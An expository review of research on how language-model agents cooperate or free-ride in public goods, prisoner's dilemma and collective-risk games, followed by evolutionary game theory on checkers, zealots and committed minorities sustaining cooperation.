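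In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on GPT-4o's contributions, but groups with more o1 players earned less. In groups with two of each model, GPT-4o began by cooperating 95% of the time and o1 20%. The two rates then moved closer together, and the group's overall cooperation rate ended below 50%.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues had seven copies of one model play 15 rounds of a similar game. Each agent got 20 tokens a round, and contributions grew by 60% before the agents shared them. Every round, each agent chose between a group whose members could reward and fine one another and a group without rewards or fines.

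Four models without special training in reasoning (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B) contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average. OpenAI's reasoning models, o1-mini, o1-preview and o3-mini, contributed between 5.4 and 12.6. o1-mini gave 5 tokens or fewer 69% of the time and o1-preview 51%, while the first four models never gave that little. Most o1-mini agents also stayed out of the group with fines.

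With o3-mini, however, average contributions rose with reasoning effort, from 9.3 tokens at low effort to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. The high-effort result comes from a single run, in which contributions swung widely. Its agents earned about 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed, probably because they fined each other so often.

### Newer models differ by developer

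By late 2026, OpenAI and its competitors had replaced all of these models. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models, including several from early 2026. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Which company developed a model explained more of this variation than the model's size, generation or ability to reason. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without extended reasoning and 26.5% with it, and Claude Haiku 4.5's rates with and without it were within a percentage point of each other.

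Cooperation also changed in opposite directions across two developers' model generations. Among OpenAI's small models, it fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 6% for GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's fast models, it rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash.

Some of the gap between the highest and lowest rates may come from how the models were tested. Sixteen of the models, mostly smaller ones, played both each other and fixed strategies, while nine larger models played only fixed strategies. But the models' responses to a partner's last move differ just as sharply. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after a defection, which is close to tit-for-tat. GPT-5 Nano cooperated only about 2% of the time even after its partner had cooperated.

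The players knew that most games would last ten rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its games up to the ninth round and never in the tenth. A selfish player who had been protecting its reputation would do the same. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. Its written reasoning referred to fairness, but Affonso could not rule out that the model had failed to work backwards from the last round.

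Newer reasoning models also seem to adjust closely to their partner's behavior. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2. These models cooperated about 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% with extortionate ones, a larger gap than in models without reasoning. In a game where cooperating was also in a player's own interest, the reasoning models always cooperated, while the others sometimes didn't. Reasoning probably makes such agents harder to exploit, but the same behavior can look selfish when their partners are selfish or when there is only one round.

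Language models that answer without reasoning first don't always cooperate reliably. *The Memory Curse* (2026) tested such models and varied how many past rounds they could see. In a public goods game, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated nearly every time, however many rounds it saw. Llama-4-Scout always cooperated when it saw no history, but only about 70% of the time when it saw 80 rounds.

### Cooperation on grounds of fairness

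Agents that reason can also cooperate and give fairness as their reason. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had copies of Gemini Pro bid for shares of a resource. With two agents, one that bids x against a bid of y receives

2x/(x + y) − x.

If both play selfishly, each bids 0.5 and earns 0.5. If both bid 0.1 instead, they get the same shares for less and earn 0.9 each. But each is then tempted to raise its bid to about 0.35, which would earn it 1.2 and leave the other with about 0.34.

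The result depended on the instructions. Agents instructed to maximise only their current-round payoff settled on the selfish equilibrium. Those instructed to maximise their total over many rounds changed their actions slowly, and where they ended up depended on how they had started. Agents lowered their bids together and came close to the highest possible total when the prompt also included an explanation that both would gain by doing so, a suggestion to use a low bid as a signal, and advice to match a cooperative partner and punish one who took advantage.

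This explains much of the contrast with the 2025 studies. Li and Shirado told their agents that the best strategy and any future interaction were uncertain. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave no advice on strategy and shuffled the agents' labels every round, so no agent could tell which others had free-ridden before. Yao and colleagues gave their agents a cooperative plan and a partner they could track from round to round. In larger groups, their agents cooperated when they could see each other's bids but not when they could see only the total.

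The fairness was also conditional. Yao and colleagues modelled each agent as valuing its own payoff, plus a weight times the others' payoffs, minus a penalty for differences between the agents' actions. They based the model on the agents' written reasoning and fitted it to their moves. In their model, the weight on others shrinks in proportion to the rounds remaining, so it is at most 0.3 with three of ten rounds left, and the agent becomes selfish at the end. The weight also drops sharply as soon as a partner bids more than the cooperative amount.

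### Tournaments against classic strategies

Whether conditional behaviour of this kind survives depends on how long players expect to keep meeting. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran evolutionary tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma that mixed language models with ten classic strategies. The main tournaments began with two copies of each of 12 types and ran for five phases. After each phase, a type's numbers grew or shrank with the square of its score relative to the average, rounded to whole players.

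The researchers used the payoffs from Axelrod's tournaments and varied the chance that a match would end after each round. The older models were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the newer ones were GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Tournament | Gemini players at the end | OpenAI players at the end | Most common at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older models, 10% chance of ending | 2 | 2 | Pavlov (6) |
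| Newer models, 10% | 2 | 3 | Bayesian program (7) |
| Newer models, 10%, random players keep arriving | 3 | 2 | Bayesian program and generous tit-for-tat (4 each) |
| Older models, 25% | 2 | 2 | Tit-for-tat (3) |
| Newer models, 25% | 2 | 2 | All equal |
| Newer models, 75% | 16 | 0 | Gemini (16) |

The Bayesian program works out which of four simple strategies its opponent is probably using, then plays the best reply. It did well in long matches because it had time to learn and apply what it learned.

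With these payoffs, cooperating with a tit-for-tat player is the best choice only if the chance of another round is more than two-thirds. That chance was 90% or 75% in the first five tournaments and 25% in the last. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 85% of the time when the chance was 90%, 77% when it was 75%, and only 2% when it was 25%. GPT-4o mini cooperated 96% of the time in the shortest matches and had disappeared by the third phase. The only survivor besides Gemini was a version of tit-for-tat that starts by defecting.

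In a separate tournament, four copies each of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku played against the Bayesian program and a random player. Each match had a 10% chance of ending after every round. All three models cooperated more than 92% of the time. The final population had six Gemini players, six Bayesian programs, five Claude players and three GPT-4o mini players. Gemini therefore adapted to both short matches and cooperative opponents.

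These tournaments are small, and Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each only once. Rounding also hides modest differences, because a type with two players keeps exactly two unless it scores about 13% below average or 12% above. The unchanged population at 25% therefore doesn't show that all 12 types did equally well. The models were instructed to maximise their score, and their training data probably included writing about the classic strategies. But familiarity alone doesn't explain the results, since two models with access to much the same literature played the shortest matches in opposite ways.

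### From groups of four to groups of hundreds

Reciprocity is harder in large groups, where punishing one free-rider also hurts everyone who contributed. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256 agents. The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini describe strategies in words and then turn them into code. Half the prompts asked for a collective strategy, using words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial", and half asked for a selfish one. For each game, the researchers collected 512 strategies of each kind from each model.

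Unlike the programs in open-source games, these could not read each other. They saw only how many others had cooperated in earlier rounds. They played 20 rounds of three games:

- **Public goods.** Each player keeps 1 point or puts it in a pot that doubles and is split equally.
- **Collective risk.** Each player keeps 1 point or gives it up to prevent a disaster. If at least half give, everyone gets 2.
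- **Common pool.** Each player takes either half of an equal share of a resource or all of it. If everyone takes half, the resource recovers fully. If everyone takes all, it is gone for good.

Willis and colleagues mixed collective and selfish strategies from the same model. They measured welfare, the group's total payoff, on a scale from the lowest possible total (0%) to the highest (100%). Welfare fell as the share of selfish strategies grew, but the pattern varied between models.

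In the public goods game, welfare among Claude and GPT strategies collapsed when the share of collective strategies fell to about 40%, and groups of mostly selfish GPT strategies earned almost the minimum. Gemini's groups did well even when every strategy was selfish, because its selfish strategies were much more willing to cooperate in the first round. But its collective strategies were less cooperative than Claude's or GPT's. In the common-pool game, Gemini's groups of four did well in any mix, but a group of 64 with only collective strategies reached only about 50%.

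In the collective-risk game, contributions are wasted once half the group has contributed. Groups did best when about half their strategies were collective and half selfish, and those with more collective strategies contributed too much. Claude's groups could reach high welfare with about 40% collective strategies, while GPT's needed about 45% and Gemini's 50%. When most strategies were selfish, welfare fell faster in larger groups.

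The researchers then simulated 512 users who could change both their model and their instruction. About every four games, each user compared results with another random user, and was more likely to copy the other user's choices if the other user had earned more. The table shows averages from the end of 100 runs of 2,000 generations each.

| | Public goods | Collective risk | Common pool |
|---|---|---|---|
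| Welfare, groups of 4 | 65% | 57% | 91% |
| Welfare, groups of 64 | 4% | 23% | 15% |
| Users choosing collective strategies, groups of 4 | 40% | 18% | 56% |
| Users choosing collective strategies, groups of 64 | 11% | 9% | 19% |

The 23% in the collective-risk game is no better than the result with no contributors. If nobody in a group of 64 gives, everyone keeps their point, which counts as 24% on this scale. The total is lowest when a group falls one contributor short.

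Group size matters for two reasons. In the public goods game, a contributor gets back half of what it gives in a group of four, but only 1/32 in a group of 64. Small groups also vary more in their mix of strategies. If half the users choose collective strategies, one in 16 groups of four will be entirely collective, and its members will earn enough for others to copy them. This practically never happens in groups of 64, so collective users almost always share a group with selfish ones who earn more.

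The difference between small and large groups remained when users played four times as many games between comparisons, and when they responded more or less strongly to payoffs. Stronger responses generally reduced the collective share.

The selfish strategies arose because users asked for them, and they spread because they earned higher payoffs, so these results don't show that reasoning made the models greedy. Willis and colleagues used small models at a low reasoning effort. The strategies could react to earlier rounds, but the model that wrote them could not intervene when something unexpected happened, and the players couldn't communicate. Agents that rethink during a game might notice a collapse and try to stop it, or they might abandon restraint sooner.

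### Contributing whatever the risk

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) let models make a new choice in every round of a collective-risk game. Six players start with 40 units each and can give 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If they give less than 120 in total, then with probability p they lose everything they have left. If they split the target equally, each player keeps 20. If nobody gives anything, each player expects to keep 40(1 − p), so reaching the target is worthwhile for the group only if p is above one half.

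The October 2026 study tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. In groups of copies, all but Grok gave roughly 20 units each at every risk above zero. All but GPT also gave when there was no risk, although this helped nobody. Human groups in the original experiment responded to the risk. Half reached the target at 90% risk and none did at 10%.

Replacing words such as "disaster" and "climate account" in the prompt with neutral ones made little difference at zero risk. Adding a statement that only the player's own final payoff mattered had a large effect on most models.

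| Average given per player | No risk, original prompt | No risk, neutral wording | No risk, selfish goal | 10% risk, selfish goal | 90% risk, selfish goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

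Only GPT then changed from giving little at low risk to giving a fair share at high risk. When the researchers asked them separately, Claude, Gemini and GPT could mostly say which plan paid more, but under the original prompt they gave almost the same amount whichever plan that was. Extreme caution might explain why they paid to avoid a 10% risk, but it doesn't explain why they paid when there was no risk.

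The models also responded poorly to partners. Huynh and colleagues grouped each model with five programs that followed simple rules. The models played exactly the best reply in only 186 of the 1,000 games, and in all of those the best reply was to give a fair share. Qwen and Grok kept giving large amounts when the target was already safe or out of reach.

Groups made up only of Gemini players always reached the target because each player gave exactly 2 in nearly every round, but this left little margin if one player gave less. Qwen usually gave 2 for nine rounds and nothing in the last. When one Qwen player replaced one of six Gemini players, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. Claude's groups gave slightly more than they needed to, so they could make up for the shortfall. One Grok player usually gave enough extra for a group with five Qwen players to reach the target.

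The same mixture of models can favour different ones depending on whom agents compare themselves with. Suppose five Gemini players give 20 each and a Qwen player gives 18, so the group misses the target by 2. At a 90% risk, each Gemini player has an expected payoff of 2 and the Qwen player has one of 2.2. If these six agents are the whole population, Qwen looks more successful and the others copy it. In a larger population, they can also see all-Gemini groups, whose members earn 20 each.

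Using payoffs from the real games, Huynh and colleagues found that copying favoured Qwen in a population of six and Gemini in a population of 30 when the risk was moderate or high. With copying in the population of six and a 90% risk, 47% of games reached the target, compared with 76% if each model had been equally likely to take over. Willis and colleagues found that larger groups did worse, but in Huynh and colleagues' study the groups stayed at six and only the population grew. In both studies, cooperation did best when small groups belonged to a much larger population.

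### Unfamiliar rules and mixed teams

Most of these games appear many times in language models' training data, so a model may be reproducing the usual answer. Affonso replaced the names of the actions with random letters, but the payoffs remained recognisable. Willis and colleagues named the public goods game in their prompt. A model that gives an equal share may likewise be reproducing the usual answer to a common kind of question.

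Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSocialJax*, made recall less useful by hiding some of the rules and changing them from one map to the next. One game is a version of the river-cleaning game from the research on shaping, in which agents must also discover which combinations of tools remove which kinds of waste. In the other, agents pick apples that grow back faster if more are left nearby. The researchers tested eight models in October 2026, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. Teams of five copies of the same model had five attempts at each map and could keep notes between attempts.

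Learning the rules usually raised the teams' scores at first, but it didn't keep the agents cooperating. In nearly every team, fewer agents cleaned as the attempts went on, and some wrote in their notes that they could leave the cleaning to others. No team kept its orchard alive for a whole attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 did best in both games, and its orchards lasted longest, so the strongest model overall also worked best with copies of itself.

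However, copies of a model may cooperate with each other unusually easily. In an experiment on managing resources, *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) classified 92% of Claude agents, 95% of Amazon's Nova agents and every Llama agent as the same cooperative type. Testing a model only with copies of itself therefore reveals little about how it will treat agents that behave differently.

Guo and colleagues also put Claude Opus 5.5 in a team with GPT-6 Sol, GLM-5.3-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. In the river game, Claude kept cleaning after it noticed that others had stopped. The mixed team collected more apples than any team made up of copies of a single model, except the all-Claude team. But Claude earned much less than it had with its copies, and the agents that cleaned least gained most.

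In the orchard, Claude gave up its restraint, writing in one note, "Leaving apples there to regrow is futile. Eat fast." The mixed team stripped the trees as quickly as the weaker models' own teams did. Cleaning the river makes apples grow for everyone, including the agent that cleans it, whereas apples left on the tree are mostly eaten by others. The size of these effects is uncertain because there were only three maps for each game.

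## Which mixes of agents keep cooperation stable

Claude Opus 5.5 showed restraint in an orchard it shared with its own copies but abandoned that restraint in a mixed team. How well an agent cooperates, and how much it earns by cooperating, can depend on how many agents of each kind are around it. Some mixes sustain cooperation for as long as they last, while others that look more cooperative soon break down.

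### Cooperators, checkers and defectors

Suppose a large population of unconditional cooperators, defectors and checkers plays the donation game with random partners. Checkers are conditional cooperators. In each meeting they find out what their partner will do, which lowers their payoff by 0.1, and they cooperate only if their partner will cooperate with them. The payoffs to the player named on the left are as follows.

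| | Against unconditional cooperator | Against checker | Against defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| **Checker** | 1.9 | 1.9 | −0.1 |
| **Defector** | 3 | 0 | 0 |

If x is the share of unconditional cooperators and y the share of defectors, the average payoffs are

- unconditional cooperators: 2 − 3y
- checkers: 1.9 − 2y
- defectors: 3x.

Checkers earn more than unconditional cooperators when defectors exceed 10% of the population, because checking then saves more than it uses up. Unconditional cooperators earn more than defectors when checkers exceed a third of the population. At both thresholds, with about 57% unconditional cooperators, 33% checkers and 10% defectors, all three types earn 1.7.

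This balance is unstable. Suppose that by chance the defectors' share drops to 8%. Checkers then earn less than unconditional cooperators, who start to displace them. Once checkers make up less than a third of the population, defectors earn more than unconditional cooperators and spread. Checking becomes worthwhile again when defectors pass 10%, but their share keeps growing until few unconditional cooperators are left. Checkers then take over, defectors become rarer than they were at the start, and the sequence begins again. Near the balance point, each cycle under the replicator dynamics is about 2.4 times as wide as the one before.

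Eventually the checkers become too rare to recover. If defectors make up 1% of the population when 20% are checkers, the defectors spread for a while and then run out of unconditional cooperators to exploit. If only 5% are checkers, which is below the threshold of about 8%, the defectors take over completely.

*The Good, the Bad and the Discriminator* (Brandt and Sigmund, 2005) describes a model by Lorens Imhof, Drew Fudenberg and Martin Nowak in which tit-for-tat players replace checkers and lose a small part of their payoff for using a more complex rule. When matches are very long, the model's formula gives the same shares of 57%, 33% and 10%. This balance is also unstable, and nearly every starting mix ends with everyone defecting.

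### How defectors can protect cooperation

Unconditional cooperators can displace checkers only while defectors make up less than 10% of the population. Suppose 12% of the population always defects, whatever it earns, while everyone else still copies successful strategies. Checkers then earn up to 1.66 and unconditional cooperators up to 1.64, so the unconditional cooperators die out. The other defectors then have nobody left to exploit, and they die out too if checkers still make up more than 5% of the population. The population settles at 88% checkers and 12% permanent defectors, and 77% of meetings end in mutual cooperation.

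Cooperation fares worse with fewer permanent defectors. If they make up only 5% of the population, the other types still go through widening cycles and end up defecting. Even in the stable mix, checkers earn less than the payoff of 2 that everyone would get if all could safely cooperate without checking.

Defectors who keep arriving from outside can have a similar effect. Brandt and Sigmund show this with tit-for-tat players who face no charge and make no mistakes. Without defectors, these players earn the same as unconditional cooperators, so the shares of the two types drift at random. In the donation game with a 90% chance of another round, the effect of a few arriving defectors depends on the share of tit-for-tat players.

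- Above 37%, the defectors die out immediately.
- Between 5.6% and 37%, the defectors spread at first, but they exploit so many unconditional cooperators that they mostly meet tit-for-tat players and then die out. This leaves tit-for-tat above 37%.
- Below 5.6%, the defectors take over.

The share of tit-for-tat players takes time to drift from 37% down to 5.6%. If defectors arrive often, they push the share back up before it gets that low. If they arrive rarely, the cooperative population may by then have too few tit-for-tat players to resist them. Brandt and Sigmund conclude that cooperators are safe only if defectors try to invade often enough.

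Mutation also changes the outcome in the model that subtracts a penalty from tit-for-tat's payoff. In an infinite population, a low, steady rate of mutation can produce a lasting cycle of strategies. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak found that a finite population spends most of its time with nearly everyone playing tit-for-tat, provided that the population is large, matches are long and mutations are rare.

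Unlike a charge, mistakes can make the shares of the three types circle a balance point in loops that neither widen nor shrink. This can happen if players sometimes fail to help when they mean to, and occasionally help when they mean to refuse. Random shocks can still push the population from one loop to another until defection takes over.

When partners change every round, players have to rely on reputation. In Brandt and Sigmund's formula for the donation game, cooperation requires each player to have more than a one in three chance of knowing what a partner did last, even if mistakes are rare and another round is almost certain. Players who pass help on to the next person they meet, instead of rewarding people who help others, always lose to defectors. People in experiments often pass help on anyway, and Brandt and Sigmund knew of no theory that explained why.

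### A few committed agents among strangers

Even a tiny share of agents with fixed behaviour can change which outcomes are stable. *Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2018) models a large population of strangers who each see a few of their partner's past actions before playing a prisoner's dilemma. Nearly everyone chooses the strategy with the highest long-run payoff, but a few agents are committed to strategies that may have lower payoffs.

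If everyone behaved alike, a partner's record wouldn't help predict what the partner will do next. Some earlier theories of cooperation among strangers relied on records being uninformative in this way. Their players earned the same by cooperating as by defecting, so they were willing to cooperate with partners who had good records and defect against the rest. Committed agents make records informative, because someone who has defected more often is more likely to defect again.

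In a prisoner's dilemma where players can see their partners' records, whether cooperation can last depends on whether a player gains more by defecting against a cooperator or against a defector. If defecting gains more against a cooperator, players would rather exploit partners with good records, so a good record brings no reward and only universal defection is stable. If it gains more against a defector, players have more reason to cooperate with partners who have good records, and cooperation can last.

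Heller and Mohlin give an example of lasting cooperation in which each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −3. Each player sees two of the partner's past actions, and the few committed agents choose at random. Everyone else cooperates after seeing no defections and defects after seeing two. After seeing one, a sixth of them defect.

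Suppose Ann sees that Ben has defected once. The chance that he is a committed agent is one in three, so the chance that he will defect on her is one in six. By defecting, she gains 5/6 × 1 + 1/6 × 3 = 4/3. On average, two future partners will see that she defected. Each has a one in six chance of defecting in response, which would lower her payoff by 4, so she can expect to lose 2 × 1/6 × 4 = 4/3. Her gain and loss are equal, so neither the players who defect after one bad report nor those who don't have a reason to change. If the share who defect after one bad report rose above a sixth, they would earn less than the others, and the share would fall back.

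The donation game lies on the border, because a player gains 1 by defecting whatever the partner does. Cooperation can still be an equilibrium, but only universal defection is evolutionarily stable. However, Heller and Mohlin show that cooperation can be stable if players see whether their partner's past meetings ended in mutual cooperation, provided that a defector gains less than half of what the victim loses. The donation game meets this condition, because the defector gains 1 and the victim loses 3.

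### Cooperators who never change

Agents with fixed behaviour can also lead others to cooperate if the others copy them. A zealot is an agent that always cooperates, whatever it earns. In *Evolution of cooperation driven by zealots* (Masuda, 2012), ordinary players update by copying someone else. They are more likely to copy a player with high fitness, but they sometimes copy one with low fitness. Zealots earn less than defectors, but they never copy anyone, so the other players always have a cooperator they might copy.

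In the donation game with a base fitness of 2, zealots can bring everyone else to cooperate if they make up 20% of the population. A lone defector has a fitness of 5 and everyone else has 4, so others are 1.25 times as likely to copy the defector as to copy any given cooperator. But zealots never copy anyone, so only 80% of the population can take up defection, and since 1.25 × 0.8 = 1, it just fails to spread. With only one zealot for every ten other players, 17.5% of the others cooperate.

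The share of zealots needed for full cooperation depends on how strongly payoffs influence whom players copy. If the base fitness were 8, payoffs would have less influence, and about 9% would be enough. In Masuda's main example, a lone defector gets 1.5, players who cooperate with each other get 1 and everyone else gets 0. Full cooperation requires one zealot for every two ordinary players when copying depends strongly on payoffs, and one for every 20 when it depends on them weakly. The starting mix of the ordinary players doesn't matter. The model assumes the zealots are present, and Masuda notes that they would not evolve in this game by themselves.

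In principle, a single zealot who always cooperates is enough to bring a finite population to universal cooperation. That is the only state the population can never leave, so chance will eventually take it there. But Nakajima and Masuda (2013), in *Evolutionary dynamics in finite populations with zealots*, found that the time this takes grows exponentially with population size unless the share of zealots is above a threshold. A few zealots in a large population might therefore have no visible effect for a very long time.

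Cardillo and Masuda (2019), in *Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots*, simulated several games with 10,000 agents, some of them zealots who always cooperated. Ordinary agents were more likely to copy another agent if it had earned more than they had. In a stag hunt, hardly any ordinary agents cooperated until zealots made up about 15% of the population, and above that share all of them did. Zealots made little difference in the prisoner's dilemma. In the hawk-dove game, they made ordinary agents slightly less cooperative, because hawks could exploit the zealots.

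How agents are connected also affects cooperation. Cardillo and Masuda found that on networks where a few agents had far more neighbours than the rest, zealots did greatly increase cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma once they exceeded about 25% of the population. In a model from *Awareness in collective decision-making* (2026), 15 committed agents in the most central positions of a network bring everyone to cooperate by sharing their opinions, but have no effect if they cooperate without sharing them.

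### When a minority sways the majority

Zealots succeed in the stag hunt because hunting stag becomes more rewarding as more people do it, so the players' actions reinforce each other. In hawk-dove, where zealots fail, the actions offset each other because claiming is more rewarding when more of the others yield. The economists John Haltiwanger and Michael Waldman showed in 1991 that this difference determines how much naive and sophisticated agents influence the overall result.

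Suppose each member of a large team chooses how many hours to work, and in equilibrium they would all choose 4. A fifth of them are naive and always work 10. The rest choose the best response to the team's average.

| How best-responders react to each extra hour in the average | Best-responders work | Team average |
|---|---|---|
| They work 0.8 hours more (reinforcing) | 6.67 | 7.33 |
| They don't react | 4 | 5.2 |
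| They work 0.8 hours less (offsetting) | 3.41 | 4.73 |

The naive members raise the average by 1.2 hours if nobody reacts to them. When actions reinforce each other, the best-responders follow them and the average rises by 3.33 hours. When actions offset each other, the best-responders cut back and the average rises by only 0.73 hours.

A sophisticated minority can completely cancel the effect of a naive majority. Suppose two-thirds of the players in the hawk-dove game claim half the time without thinking about it, and the other third are best-responders who can't tell whom they are facing. Claiming is the better choice while the overall rate of claiming is below two-thirds, so the best-responders claim every time. This brings the overall rate to two-thirds, the same as if everyone were a best-responder.

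Camerer and Fehr's *When Does "Economic Man" Dominate Social Behavior?* applies the same reasoning to selfish and fair-minded people. A selfish minority can lead a fair-minded majority to act selfishly if its behaviour gives them a reason to, and a fair-minded minority can likewise lead a selfish majority to cooperate.

Suppose that in a public goods game, 80% of a large group give everything they have in the first round and then match the previous round's average contribution. The other 20% always give nothing. The average falls by a fifth each round, and by the tenth it is 11% of what the group could give. By then, the majority gives almost as little as the minority, although nobody's preferences have changed.

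When four players contribute to a pot that is doubled and shared equally, a selfish player gains half a point by keeping a point instead of giving it. If one of the four is certain to fine every free-rider a full point, the three selfish players do better by giving. Similarly, in the repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, a 10% chance of meeting a reciprocator was enough to keep selfish players cooperating until near the end.

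### Best-responders among imitators

Zealots have influence because others copy them, so they have no effect on a best-responder, who defects in the donation game whatever anyone else does. When 20% of the population are zealots and the rest are copiers, all the copiers learn to cooperate. If best-responders replace half of the copiers, only about 20% of the remaining copiers cooperate, because they also copy the best-responders, who get a higher fitness than the zealots by defecting.

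Mixing best-responders with imitators can also prevent a population from settling. *Heterogeneous Mixed Populations of Coordinating, Anticoordinating, and Imitating Individuals* (Le, Rajaee and Ramazi, 2022) studies three kinds of agent that take turns reconsidering whether to cooperate. Conformists cooperate when enough others do, and nonconformists cooperate when few others do. Both are best-responders, but with different payoffs. Imitators copy whoever is earning the most. A population of only conformists or only nonconformists always settles, but populations that combine the types may fluctuate forever.

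Even when such a population can settle, its members' types may not determine how much they cooperate. In one example with 75 agents, 20 of them imitators, the population can come to rest with 24, 30, 36 or 46 cooperators. In the state with 30 cooperators, 15 of the imitators cooperate and five defect. They stay divided only because the highest-earning cooperator and the highest-earning defector both earn 45. If one agent changes its action, the tie can break, and the imitators will all start to copy the same side. Le and colleagues found more generally that a resting state is likely to be stable only if the imitators all cooperate or all defect.

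Imitators can make a population's behaviour more extreme. They may spread cooperation well beyond the agents who have their own reason to cooperate, but they can abandon it just as quickly.

### Programmed cooperators among people

People don't always copy whoever is doing best. Masuda cites a prisoner's dilemma experiment in which participants failed to do so about 30% of the time. In the models, this imperfect copying allows a few zealots to have a large effect.

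In 2011, Siddharth Suri and Duncan Watts tested whether cooperation spreads through a network. They ran online public goods games in which 24 players each shared a pot with their neighbours. In some games, programs took a few of the places and either always gave everything or always gave nothing. People gave more when their neighbours gave a lot, but just as readily gave less when their neighbours gave little. The generous programs influenced only the people directly connected to them.

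A committed minority had much more influence in an experiment by Damon Centola and colleagues, which Cardillo and Masuda suggest as a model for testing their own results on people. Participants earned money by agreeing on a name for a pictured face. After a group had settled on a name, members working for the researchers began to insist on a different one, which took over when these members made up about a quarter of the group. Choosing a name is a pure coordination game, so once enough people use the new name, everyone else earns more by switching. In a public goods game, by contrast, a person surrounded by generous neighbours still earns more by keeping the money.
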